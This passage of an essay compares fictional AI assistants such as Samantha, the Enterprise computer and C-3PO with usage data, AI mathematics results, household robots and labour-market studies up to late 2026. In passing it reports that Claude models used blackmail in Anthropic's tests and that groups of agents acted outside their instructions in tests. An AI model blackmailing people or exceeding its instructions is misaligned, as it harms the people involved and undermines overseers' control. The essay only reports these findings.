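Samantha holds thousands of other conversations in *Her*, a small number compared with ChatGPT's user base, which was around 700 million people a week in August 2025. GPT-4o had been the standard model for most of them. Samantha is one mind that takes part in all her conversations and loves many of the other users, so Theodore has rivals. GPT-4o's conversations ran separately, so one user's confidences did not enter another's chat and there was little cause for jealousy. But one decision by one company could end all its users' relationships with it on the same day. The assistants in *Her* also disappear all at once, though for a different reason.

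### Engineers who grew up on science fiction

In their book *Myth-Made Machines* (2026), Dave Bradley and Kelly Vero trace ideas about artificial servants back to the golden workers of the Greek god Hephaestus. They argue in TechRadar's *If we don't like it, we'll kill it* that stories have shaped how people talk about AI, what they expect from it and, in some cases, what engineers have built.

Bradley cites a 2022 study in which 93% of British astronomers said they enjoyed science fiction and 69% said it had influenced their career decisions. These figures would be more informative alongside those for another profession, such as accountants. They also concern career choice, and a work like *Star Trek* can lead someone into astronomy without resembling what astronomers find.

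Bradley cites Pete Bonasso, who has worked on AI for NASA and credits HAL 9000 as an inspiration. He also sees the tradition of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics in the "Robot Constitution" that Google DeepMind published in 2024. Asimov's fictional laws require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order of priority.

Patents give researchers a larger body of evidence, because a patent has to describe an invention and show that it is new. New York University's 1997 patent filing on animated characters mentions the Metaverse, the virtual world in Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. When Charles Hall tried to patent a waterbed, the examiner at first refused, citing a hydraulic bed in Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Such references are rare, but this doesn't show that the influence is rare, because inventors must disclose earlier work that could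 make their invention unpatentable but need not mention what inspired them.

Matching stories to later inventions by date has the opposite problem of finding influence where there was none. Hugo Gernsback, a science fiction magazine editor, described something very like radar in a 1911 story. Robert Watson-Watt, who later helped develop radar, had not known about the story and was astonished when somebody showed it to him.

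Messeni Petruzzelli, Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Consumers’ reaction to sci-fi as a source of information for technological development*, studied Twitter messages and patents related to the technologies in *Black Mirror*, a television series in which new technology usually goes wrong. They reasoned that a company can't easily find out whether people would want a product that doesn't exist, but it can read what viewers write about a fictional version. In most cases, the level of discussion changed significantly after an episode first aired. In fewer cases, the average number of related patents filed per day also changed significantly.

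This modestly supports the idea that engineers build what they watch. Advances in a real technology could have prompted both the episode and the patents. Some changes would also appear by chance, because a statistical test at the usual 5% threshold finds a change in about one in twenty cases where nothing has changed. The mechanism the researchers propose is market research, in which a company responds to what viewers say they want, rather than a founder pursuing a childhood favorite.

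### The wrong lessons

In a 2023 essay for Scientific American, the novelist Charles Stross complained that technology leaders had mistaken dystopian science fiction novels for instruction manuals, and gave Mark Zuckerberg's $10 billion attempt to build the Metaverse as one example. He wrote that novelists work to earn a living and reuse ideas that earlier readers liked, and that any foresight is a coincidence. If he is right, a designer who copies a science fiction novel is mostly copying ideas that entertained earlier readers.

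Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna discussed the essay with the reporter Reo Eveleth in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Building Worlds Through Better Reading* (2025). Bender thought that technology leaders admire the machines in these stories, regard them as inevitable, and ignore what the stories show about how people react to them. Altman's post is a reasonable example, since the film he referred to ends with the assistant abandoning its user.

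Eveleth was less sure that these leaders are trying to build what they read about, and thought they may have taken more from stories in which a clever, bullied boy ends up in charge. Eveleth also did not believe that better books would change them, because many of them already love Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which portray a socialist utopia. This is a problem for the claim that fiction has a strong influence, because a novel explains little about what its readers build if they take from it only what they already wanted.

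Designers might also copy the relationship between master and servant without noticing it. An article in The Conversation argues that this story dominates ideas about AI, from Čapek's robots to a 1950s advertisement that promised everybody a personal robot "slave" by 1965. Google has described its assistant as learning a user's habits in order to serve them, and Azuma Hikari, a Japanese AI character, claims to have missed her master while he was out. Rohit Prasad, on becoming head of Alexa, told Amazon's website that he wanted it to be an "assistant, adviser, and companion for anyone, anywhere," which are all human roles.

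Fiction may not be needed to explain why companies make obedient, convenient assistants, since people will pay for such machines whether or not they have read science fiction. But it could explain why so many of these products have a name and a pleasant manner, when other convenient machines, such as dishwashers, have neither.

### Scoring a story that designers copied

Because designers copy stories, a count of correct predictions can overstate what the writers foresaw. Suppose a television series shows an assistant with 20 features, six of which would have appeared in real products even without the series. Designers who love the series then copy eight more. A comparison of the series with the products will find 14 matches, although the writers foresaw only six. The products alone can't reveal the lower number, because a copied feature looks the same as a foreseen one.

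Amazon and Google both had the *Enterprise* computer in mind, so looking at the second company's product adds little evidence that *Star Trek* predicted the technology. The best evidence would come from inventors who didn't know the story, as when Watson-Watt developed radar without knowing that Gernsback had described it in fiction. Even then, the writer may have taken the idea from engineers. A German inventor, Christian Hülsmeyer, had patented a device for detecting ships by reflected radio waves several years before Gernsback's story was published.

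Fiction's influence can also make a sound forecast look wrong. If a film shows a computer locking an astronaut out of his ship, and engineers respond by fitting every real airlock with a manual handle, the accident never happens. Someone scoring the film's predictions would count this one as a failure, even though the danger was real and the film helped prevent it.

Features that designers could not copy or did not control are a better test of foresight. Amazon said it wanted to build the Star Trek computer and had more than a thousand people working on Alexa by 2016, but for about a decade its customers had a speaker that was mainly good for music and timers. Nothing in the series suggested that looking up a fact and holding a conversation would be such different problems, or that the company behind the computer would want it to sell things. *Her* was wrong about who would end the relationship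 between a person and an AI. Its makers had no say in how OpenAI would retire a model, so the error counts fully against the film as a forecast.

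## What deployed AI systems are like

Amazon and OpenAI had particular fictional assistants in mind, but their customers could use the products however they liked. By August 2026, more than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Records of how people use these products are a better guide to living with an AI system than a company's account of what it hoped to build.

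### Typing to the machine

Fictional AIs such as C-3PO, HAL and Samantha hold spoken conversations, but people mostly type to ChatGPT. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) calls the exchange of written messages "the most typical interaction", although ChatGPT had offered spoken conversation since 2023. The paper doesn't report how much use is spoken, so the exact share of typing is unknown.

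People often type to AI systems rather than speak to them, partly because of what they want from them. A crew member in science fiction who orders tea doesn't need to see the order again. Someone who asks for a letter to her landlord needs text she can read over, change and send, so hearing it read aloud would be little help. Typing is also more private than speaking on a train.

Images have become a much larger part of ChatGPT use. Requests to make, find or interpret images and other media rose from 2.0% of messages in July 2024 to 8.8% in September 2026, according to OpenAI data reported in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026). An outside estimate is higher. SparkToro, a market research company, analyzed nearly 42,000 conversations from January to October 2026, collected by the firm Verso from Americans who agreed to link their ChatGPT accounts.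 Images and visual design were the most common category, at 17.6%, according to Search Engine Journal's *6.9% Of ChatGPT Conversations Showed Purchase Intent In U.S. Panel*. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the people in the panel volunteered and SparkToro counted whole conversations instead of single messages.

A tenant can now show an AI system a photograph of a dripping tap instead of describing it. The film *Her* anticipated this by having Theodore carry a phone in his shirt pocket so that Samantha, an AI, can see where they are going.

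### What people ask for

OpenAI has continued the 2025 paper's work in a regular data series called Signals. Each month, a language model sorts a million messages from adults with individual accounts into topics, and no person reads them. The table compares the first and latest months, using figures from Rijo and, for information seeking, from Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data*. The last row is what remains after subtracting the other rows.

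| Topic | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance, such as how-to advice, tutoring and fitness | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing, including editing and translation | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 16.7% | 20.2% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Technical help with programming, mathematics or data | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Everything else, including self-expression | 7.6% | 16.9% |

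Over the same period, the share of messages related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. But Chatterji and colleagues found that work messages to ChatGPT more than tripled in the year to June 2025, to about 716 million a day, while other messages grew eightfold. Programmers have also moved to coding agents, which the Signals data exclude, along with business accounts.

Most of this would be familiar to the crew of the *Enterprise*, who also want facts and need small jobs done. The 2025 paper sorted messages by purpose as well as topic. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked ChatGPT to produce something, and 11% expressed a view or feeling without asking for anything. In two thirds of the writing requests, the user supplied the text, such as a draft to improve or a page to translate.

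Users asked for tutoring or teaching in about one message in ten, so the Primer, the talking schoolbook in *The Diamond Age*, is a useful picture of ordinary use, even though it is only modestly famous.

The mix of uses differs between products. In the 2025 paper, 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, compared with 33% of work-related conversations in Anthropic's study of Claude from the same year. Chatterji and colleagues attribute the difference partly to different users and partly to Anthropic counting only questions that might be part of someone's job.

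Estimates can differ even for one product. The 2025 paper put information seeking at 24% of use in mid-2025, while Signals gives 18.3% for June 2025, although both used the same instructions to sort the messages. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI has not explained the gap. A change of two or three percentage points between months is therefore weak evidence of a real change in use, but the fall in writing is far too large to come from this kind of discrepancy.

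People also find more uses for the product over time. Six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task as in their first month, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). Luger and Sellen's users of early voice assistants instead fell back on simple requests. One likely reason is that a language model attempts nearly anything, so users don't have to discover which skills somebody programmed into it.

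### How common is Samantha's role?

In the 2025 paper, 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% were games and role play. The writer Marc Zao-Sanders had ranked therapy and companionship as the most common use of generative AI, but he gathered his examples by hand from sites such as Reddit, where people are probably more likely to post about falling in love with a chatbot than about asking it to convert a recipe to metric.

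Two features of the 2025 study may have made the share too low. Chatterji and colleagues sampled one message from each conversation, so a long personal conversation counted the same as a single practical question. They also excluded conversations that users had deleted, and people may be more likely to delete intimate ones. Even a share of 1.9% would have meant about 50 million messages a day in June 2025.

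The share may have grown since then. The category in the last row of the table more than doubled in two years. It includes greetings, chitchat, personal reflection and role play, but also messages that the software couldn't classify, so the 17% figure doesn't measure companionship alone. In *Ako Slováci používajú umelú inteligenciu?*, Mikolaj calculates from the same data that about 29% of messages in Slovakia in September 2026 expressed something without asking for anything. These may include messages like "thanks, that worked".

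About 15% of conversations are for life advice, according to internal OpenAI documents obtained by The New York Times and described in The Geek's *Люди всё чаще доверяют ChatGPT личную жизнь. В OpenAI заметили тревожную тенденцию*. Nearly half of these, or roughly 7% of all conversations, are about relationships, mostly with humans, and dealing with other people. One man used ChatGPT and Claude to write his dating profile, prepare for dates and analyze his conversations with the women he met, some of which he had secretly recorded. OpenAI found that such advice sometimes strengthened a user's first emotional reaction when it should have helped them see the situation from outside.

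Anthropic found a similar pattern in 2025. About 2.9% of Claude conversations were for emotional support, advice or company, and companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5%.

On these figures, people use chatbots more often to write personal letters, as Theodore does for a living, than for companionship, which Samantha provides. Personal writing and communication was the second most common kind of writing request in the 2025 paper.

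Most people don't spend long with a chatbot either. Teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and under 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). These are OpenAI's own figures, published while it was under pressure about risks to children. A low average also doesn't rule out a few very heavy users, who are the people *Her* is about. People who mainly want an artificial partner may instead choose apps made for that purpose, and none of these studies covers those apps.

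Most users' relationship with AI is more like a crew's relationship with the ship's computer than a romance. But users also ask AI for advice about family problems, which fictional crews rarely ask of their computers.

### What AI did in mathematics in 2026

AI systems exceed experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. Writers on AI often call such uneven abilities "jagged". The systems' strengths are easiest to see in mathematics.

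In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, a collection mathematicians now call "The Drop". Nobody has independently verified the collection as a whole. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results in it.

A result with much better support came the following month. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. Mathematicians use these points to help estimate how often prime numbers occur. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, had recently speculated that a proof made with AI might come in 2050.

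Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code instead of a paper. The code is in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel tests each step against basic rules of logic. Unlike a language model, the kernel is conventional software that follows exact instructions, so using it to check another computer's work is less circular than it may seem. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have also written the kernel several times in different languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others.

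A checker can confirm only that the code proves the theorem it states. The testers therefore also confirmed with two separate tools that Alpöge's theorem matched the standard statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they finished in a day.

Claude worked with Alpöge, who directed the project toward a promising approach. Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics, and no human yet fully understands the resulting proof. The problem may not have needed AI. Hours after the announcement, another mathematician released a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI, and mathematicians are still checking it. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was delighted that somebody had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying"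 that the proof came from AI.

The length of software tasks that AI systems can complete has risen similarly. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. For GPT-4, released in 2023, this was about three and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but adds that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A 50% success rate is impressive on tasks that take a person two working days, but few people would accept it for housework.

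### Moravec's paradox

The most common robot in ordinary homes is a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner, on sale since 2002. In fiction, robots such as C-3PO and Helen O'Loy could do housework as a matter of course.

Companies are trying to build something closer to C-3PO. In October 2025, the robotics firm 1X began taking orders for Neo, a humanoid household robot, at $20,000 or $499 a month. For chores Neo had not learned, the company planned to have an employee steer it remotely and look through its cameras. When a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, a human operator controlled it for every chore she saw, and putting three items in a dishwasher took about five minutes. That test was a year old when Claude helped prove the Riemann Hypothesis, and such robots have probably improved since, but the contrast between the robot's housework and Claude's mathematics is still striking.

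Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described this contrast, now called Moravec's paradox, in 1988. He wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

His explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly left fewer descendants. Brains therefore evolved a lot of machinery for these tasks, which works without conscious effort. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people are not very good at it. They judge a task's difficulty by how hard it feels, so algebra seems harder than picking up a wet glass, even though picking up the glass may need far more computation.

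A second reason applies to language models, which learn from written examples. People have written down a vast amount of mathematics, but almost nobody writes down how hard their fingers press on a glass as it starts to slip. Trial and error is also less expensive in mathematics, because failed proofs don't break anything.

The paradox generally holds but has exceptions. Waymo's taxis operate without a driver, even though driving depends heavily on perception. But lanes, signs and rules make roads more uniform than kitchen drawers, which vary from home to home.

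Screenwriters had little reason to notice any of this, because an actor in a gold robot suit can walk across a room without anyone having to work out how to make a robot walk.

### Why a wedding may be harder than a proof

Some ordinary tasks are difficult for AI even though they require no physical work. *Understanding AI* suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding or produce a podcast. This is a possibility rather than a test result, but there is a plausible reason, other than Moravec's paradox, to expect it.

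Suppose a wedding needs 50 arrangements and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time. The chance that all 50 are right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Now suppose something catches every mistake and lets the agent try once more. Each arrangement then fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.04% of the time, and the chance that all 50 are right rises to about 98%.

Lean supplies that kind of check for mathematics, identifying the wrong step immediately and as often as necessary. Nothing similar exists for a seating plan. The agent may not have been told that two uncles haven't spoken since 2011, and the bride's family may not discover the mistake until the wedding. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and equally serious, which real errors aren't, but it shows how a system could be excellent at long proofs and mediocre at long errands without being less intelligent when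 it runs the errands.

Deployed AI products sometimes fail at simple but important tasks. In October 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense Media reported that the teenage version of ChatGPT often alerted parents late, or not at all, when the group's test accounts discussed self-harm. OpenAI answered that the testers may have finished before the parental controls had fully taken effect. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, Geo News reports. Either way, the task takes little intelligence. The system has to recognize trouble and reliably tell the right adult, which a film could show an assistant doing in one line of dialogue.

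### Scalzi against Guadamuz

The novelist and former film critic John Scalzi thinks cinema has led people to expect far too much of AI. In *Hollywood Totally Lied to Us About AI*, he calls real AI "less intelligent than a chicken, even if it has a better vocabulary." Guadamuz takes nearly the opposite view, writing on TechnoLlama that even the Borg, the machine-human collective in *Star Trek*, are dumber than an average modern language model.

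Scalzi was writing in 2024 and Guadamuz in July 2026, about two years later. Scalzi's essay mentions *Atlas*, a film released in May 2024, as a few months old. He also makes fun of Google's AI for recommending glue on pizza, which was news at the same time as the film.

Scalzi and Guadamuz also have different abilities in mind. Guadamuz is thinking of knowledge and calculation. Scalzi's best example is a scene in *Star Wars* in which stormtroopers are about to catch C-3PO and R2-D2. The droids lock themselves in a closet and pretend to be victims. When the stormtroopers let them out, C-3PO sends the soldiers the wrong way and gets permission to leave for maintenance. To do this, he has to understand what his enemies believe, invent a plan on the spot, lie convincingly and walk out of the door.

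Scalzi says of this scene that Claude would never think of hiding in a closet to deceive stormtroopers, and that at best it could use such a trick only if the trick were already in its data. The first claim now looks wrong, because Claude models later used blackmail in Anthropic's tests, and blackmail takes some grasp of what another person knows and fears. The second may be right, if Anthropic is correct that the models learned this behavior from their training text.

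Scalzi also writes that creativity and ingenuity are beyond AI, and that users soon run into firm limits. That claim is hard to defend for mathematics after the Riemann proof. As far as anyone knows, Claude's training data contained no finished proof to copy, and the mathematician directing the work says that Claude often outpaced him.

Scalzi is still right about the rest of C-3PO. No company sells a machine that can improvise its way out of a closet, past armed guards and back to the ship, and walking may be harder for a machine than lying. He is also right that C-3PO feels fear, relief and irritation, and nobody has shown that a chatbot does. He traces film AIs to older stories about creatures that were once human or almost human, such as Frankenstein's monster, golems and vampires. Writers had no working artificial mind to observe, so they gave their AIs human minds and the full set of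 human abilities.

That borrowing explains how both complaints can be fair. A human character who is good at mathematics can also find a room in a building, and the scriptwriters gave their machines the same balance of abilities. Data is stronger and faster than his colleagues, and could take over almost any of their duties. A language model lacks this balance. It can't carry a tray, but it is more useful than Data as a writer, tutor and translator for people at home, and may rival him as a mathematician.

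Guadamuz's comparison is also a little unfair, because he compares what the best models of 2026 can do with what fictional machines do on screen. The *Enterprise* computer might be able to write a good sonnet, but hardly anybody asks it to.

### Thirty thousand agents at once

Real agents are too numerous to introduce by name, as films usually do with robots. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were running at once on a single internal platform, three times the 10,000 copies of an office program in the imaginary firm. If they ran for all 168 hours of the week, they would work as many hours as about 126,000 people on 40-hour weeks.

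The comparison covers only hours. An agent may spend some of them waiting for another program to finish, repeating another agent's work, or producing something that an employee throws away. Converting the 126,000 into a number of employees would require knowing how much useful work each agent completed.

Still, the platform belongs to one company, whereas the *Enterprise* carries about a thousand people and one Data.

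With software, it isn't clear what counts as one machine. A company trains a model once and stores the result as a file of numbers. It loads this file onto many computers, each of which handles many conversations. A billion people may therefore be using one machine, thousands or many millions, depending on whether one counts models, running copies or conversations. C-3PO has one personality, one memory and one body, so viewers never have to ask which of them makes him one droid.

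Agents also don't last the way fictional characters do. A program can start one to fix a fault in some code and end it an hour later. Little fiction covers how to supervise such agents, which is a practical difficulty because groups of agents have acted outside their instructions in tests.

### Renting an assistant

Luke Skywalker owns C-3PO and can give him away. A ChatGPT subscriber only rents access and has nothing to give.

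OpenAI offers individuals a free ChatGPT plan and three paid ones, Go, Plus and Pro. People on the more expensive plans use ChatGPT more for work. In September 2026, about 25% of messages on the free plan were related to work, compared with 42% on Go, 51% on Plus and 68% on Pro, according to Mikolaj. These figures can't show whether paying users have more demanding jobs or send more of their work to a service they have paid for.

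OpenAI sells advertising only on ChatGPT's free and low-cost Go plans, where most requests are personal (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) suggested that the shift toward personal use might therefore help the company. Rand Fishkin, who runs SparkToro, is doubtful. In the American panel his firm analyzed, only about 7% of conversations showed any intention to buy something, and about 88% of ChatGPT's replies named no brand, product or business. These figures could disappoint advertisers and give OpenAI a reason to steer more conversations toward shopping, as Amazon has done with Alexa.

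The company can replace the assistant as well. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 in its first three years. Chatterji and colleagues note that OpenAI occasionally changes the numbers inside a model too. The company can also rewrite the system prompt, the instructions it sends to the model along with everything the user types. This can make the assistant more cheerful or more cautious overnight without new training.

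OpenAI may replace the model behind ChatGPT while users keep their saved conversations, as people attached to GPT-4o discovered. In Star Wars, a memory wipe has the opposite effect on C-3PO, who loses his memories but remains the same fussy droid.

OpenAI also decides which version a person gets. Its service for teenagers turns on automatically when the company estimates that a user is under 18. The usage figures depend on similar control, since OpenAI could not sort a million messages a month if the conversations stayed in people's homes. In Star Wars, no third party could publish statistics on Luke's conversations with C-3PO. OpenAI removes identifying details before sorting the messages, and users can opt out.

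Emily Bender thinks treating AI as a character makes all this harder to notice. *Get a reality check on 'Blade Runner' and other AI visions* (Boyle, 2026) reports her view that the worst fault in portrayals of AI is to make programs sound responsible for what companies do. Ryan Calo, a law professor at Bender's university, adds that when people act through technology, "there are people present who don't appear to be there." When an assistant recommends a hotel, those people might include an advertiser, the employees who wrote the system prompt and a manager with a sales target.

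Some companies, including Meta and DeepSeek, publish the numbers that make up certain models, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run a private copy instead of renting access. The family with the lonely grandfather could give him a companion of this kind, and no company could withdraw it, raise its price or change its manner. But someone in the family would have to keep the computer running and install any improvements, much as a farmer who buys a secondhand droid has to maintain it himself.

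## Measured effects on work and daily life

By late 2026, ChatGPT had been in public use for four years. That is long enough to start using payroll records and sales figures to answer the sixth comparison question, how a capable assistant changes society.

### What each view predicts for the first years

Many films show advanced AI in a society that is otherwise unchanged. If that were a forecast, employment and output should be about the same as they would have been without AI, no matter how many people use it. The table compares this forecast with the normal technology view, labeled slow diffusion, and with the rapid disruption that critics such as the AI Futures Project expect.

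| Measure | Unchanged society | Slow diffusion | Rapid disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use** | Possibly wide, with no visible effect | Fast among individuals, slow in firms | Fast, led by people who don't wait for permission |
| **Employment** | As before | Little change overall, with some occupations affected | Losses that spread and speed up |
| **Output of AI users** | As before | Large gains on single tasks, small gains in finished work | Large gains that reach finished work |
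| **AI research** | As before | Faster, but limited by chips, data and experiments | Faster each year, as AI improves AI |

Slow diffusion and rapid disruption are hard to tell apart early on, because both allow for several years in which most workplaces look normal. They differ mainly in whether the effects then build up gradually or keep accelerating. The entries also come from each side's general arguments rather than published numerical forecasts, so a finding that falls between two columns does little to show which side is right.

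### Who uses AI, and what firms gain

ChatGPT passed a billion users within four years of its release, but American firms have adopted AI more slowly. In the U.S. Census Bureau's regular survey of a representative sample of firms, 3.7% said they used AI in September 2023, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. The share was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed reports just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026.

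Comparing the first and last figures would exaggerate the growth, because the bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A furniture maker that used a chatbot only for its advertising could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that the share grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old question alone. Firms have also predicted their own adoption well lately. At the end of 2025, slightly over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, close to the share that did.

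*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts the share of firms using AI at 18% around the start of 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In a separate survey that Allen cites, about 41% of individuals said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, but some of these people probably work for firms whose managers would say the firm doesn't use AI, much like the doctors who consult a chatbot without asking the hospital.

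For *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026, more than a third of them top executives. Among organizations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were expanding their use of agents beyond trials, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. Most respondents who use AI (80%) thought it had made them personally more productive. Yet only 37% said it had added anything to their organization's operating profit, about the same as in 2025.

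AI use rose, but no more companies reported profiting from it, which fits the normal technology view best. The profit figure doesn't show the size of the gain, however, so a company that earned 1% more because of AI in 2025 and 4% more in 2026 would count the same in both years. The share of respondents who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its effect significant also stayed at about 6%, which partly addresses this problem. All these answers are opinions, and few companies can know what they would have earned without AI.

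### Young workers in exposed jobs

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. They followed a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could take over, and divided the ranking into fifths.

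They found no sign of mass job losses. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 jobs they started with, young workers in the exposed group now have 89 instead of the 110 they would have if they had kept pace, a gap of 19%. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

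The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, rather than dismissing those they already employed. AI has hardly affected base pay. A job that a company never advertises is harder to show on film than a clerk losing his job to a robot.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which distinguish handing over a task from getting help with it. Employment fell for the youngest workers in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over. In occupations where people mostly get help, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is the best evidence that AI contributed to the gap, because there is no obvious reason a general slump in hiring would follow that distinction.

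The three economists describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused. Employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. ADP's clients are also larger than the average firm, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys.

Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. In a regression by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, young people's employment growth was about 18 percentage points lower in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. The gap was about 9 points after they adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Part of the original gap may therefore reflect something other than AI that hurt occupations that hire graduates. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn from textbooks, the adjustment would also remove part of AI's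 own effect.

### Remote work as a rival explanation

The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB, in *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026), that the decline in junior hiring seemed to start about six months before ChatGPT's release. He suspects the cause is remote work rather than AI. A new employee who sits beside experienced colleagues can learn by watching and interrupting them. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research showing that training new employees costs more when people work remotely, which gives employers a reason to hire fewer beginners.

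The two explanations are hard to separate because jobs that can be done from home usually consist of reading and writing on a screen, which language models also do. Researchers who hold remote work constant get very different results. In Lambert and Schindler's data, doing so reduces the apparent effect of AI to about zero. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that adjusting for the change in remote work leaves the decline among workers under 30 almost as large, while adjusting for its level as well cuts the decline by a third to a half. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the 18-point difference they had found fell only to about 15 points.

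AI may also affect how much people work remotely, for example if a company lets people work from home because a chatbot can answer their questions. Holding remote work constant would then leave out part of AI's effect.

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young graduates and non-graduates alike, and concludes that AI is probably not the cause. This is a good reason not to blame AI for all of recent graduates' problems, but it is a weaker objection to the ADP findings, which compare young people in more exposed jobs with people of the same age in less exposed ones. A poor market for everyone under 26 would lower employment in both groups. It could produce a gap only if it affected one group more, which is possible because people in exposed jobs tend to start work later and so depend more on current hiring.

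Four months after ChatGPT's release, writing jobs on one online freelance platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%, according to a study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Remote work is unlikely to have caused such a sudden change, since many freelancers worked remotely long before ChatGPT. The same report cites a 24% rise in demand for freelance machine learning programmers, as well as national studies in Denmark and the United States that found no clear relationship between AI and total employment.

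AI has so far led to fewer workforce reductions than managers expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to reduce their organization's workforce within a year, about twice the share who now report that it did. For the coming year, 39% expect a reduction.

The timing of new jobs could also make the early figures look worse than the eventual outcome. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (November 2026) uses American records that begin in 1978 to separate employment at existing firms from employment at firms founded later. Its thesis is that job losses show up before job creation. An insurer can stop hiring claims clerks this year, but the companies that might employ those people in new kinds of work don't exist yet. In the past, each generation of new firms kept about 80% of its initial employment. But those firms hired people because nothing else could do the work,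 and a firm founded in 2035 might start by running a thousand copies of a program instead.

Together, the employment figures fit slow diffusion better than either alternative. If AI had left society unchanged, there would be no gap to explain, although remote work and education may account for much of this one. Rapid disruption would eventually have to affect experienced workers, and by June 2026 it hadn't. But the gap widened by four percentage points in eleven months, which both of the other views would allow.

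### Doubling output at one software company

Software is the best place to look for large effects, because programmers adopted AI early and keep precise records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year. He planned to measure productivity in pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review before they are added to the product. The company did not limit how much each engineer could spend on AI.

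The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after that person began using AI, relative to colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same month. Busy developers tend to adopt AI earlier, so comparing users with non-users would have attributed existing differences in output to AI.

Average output slightly more than doubled in ten months, from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The announcement itself made little difference. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing as that person used it more. After removing changes that affected the whole company, He and colleagues attribute a 46% increase to AI. This estimate is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods gave much smaller estimates, one of them indistinguishable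 from zero.

The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so engineers didn't reach the target merely by splitting their work into smaller pieces. At most a fifth of the gain came from working more days. Output rose by about 44% in parts of the product begun since 2022, but only by about 12% in older parts, an increase that could be due to chance.

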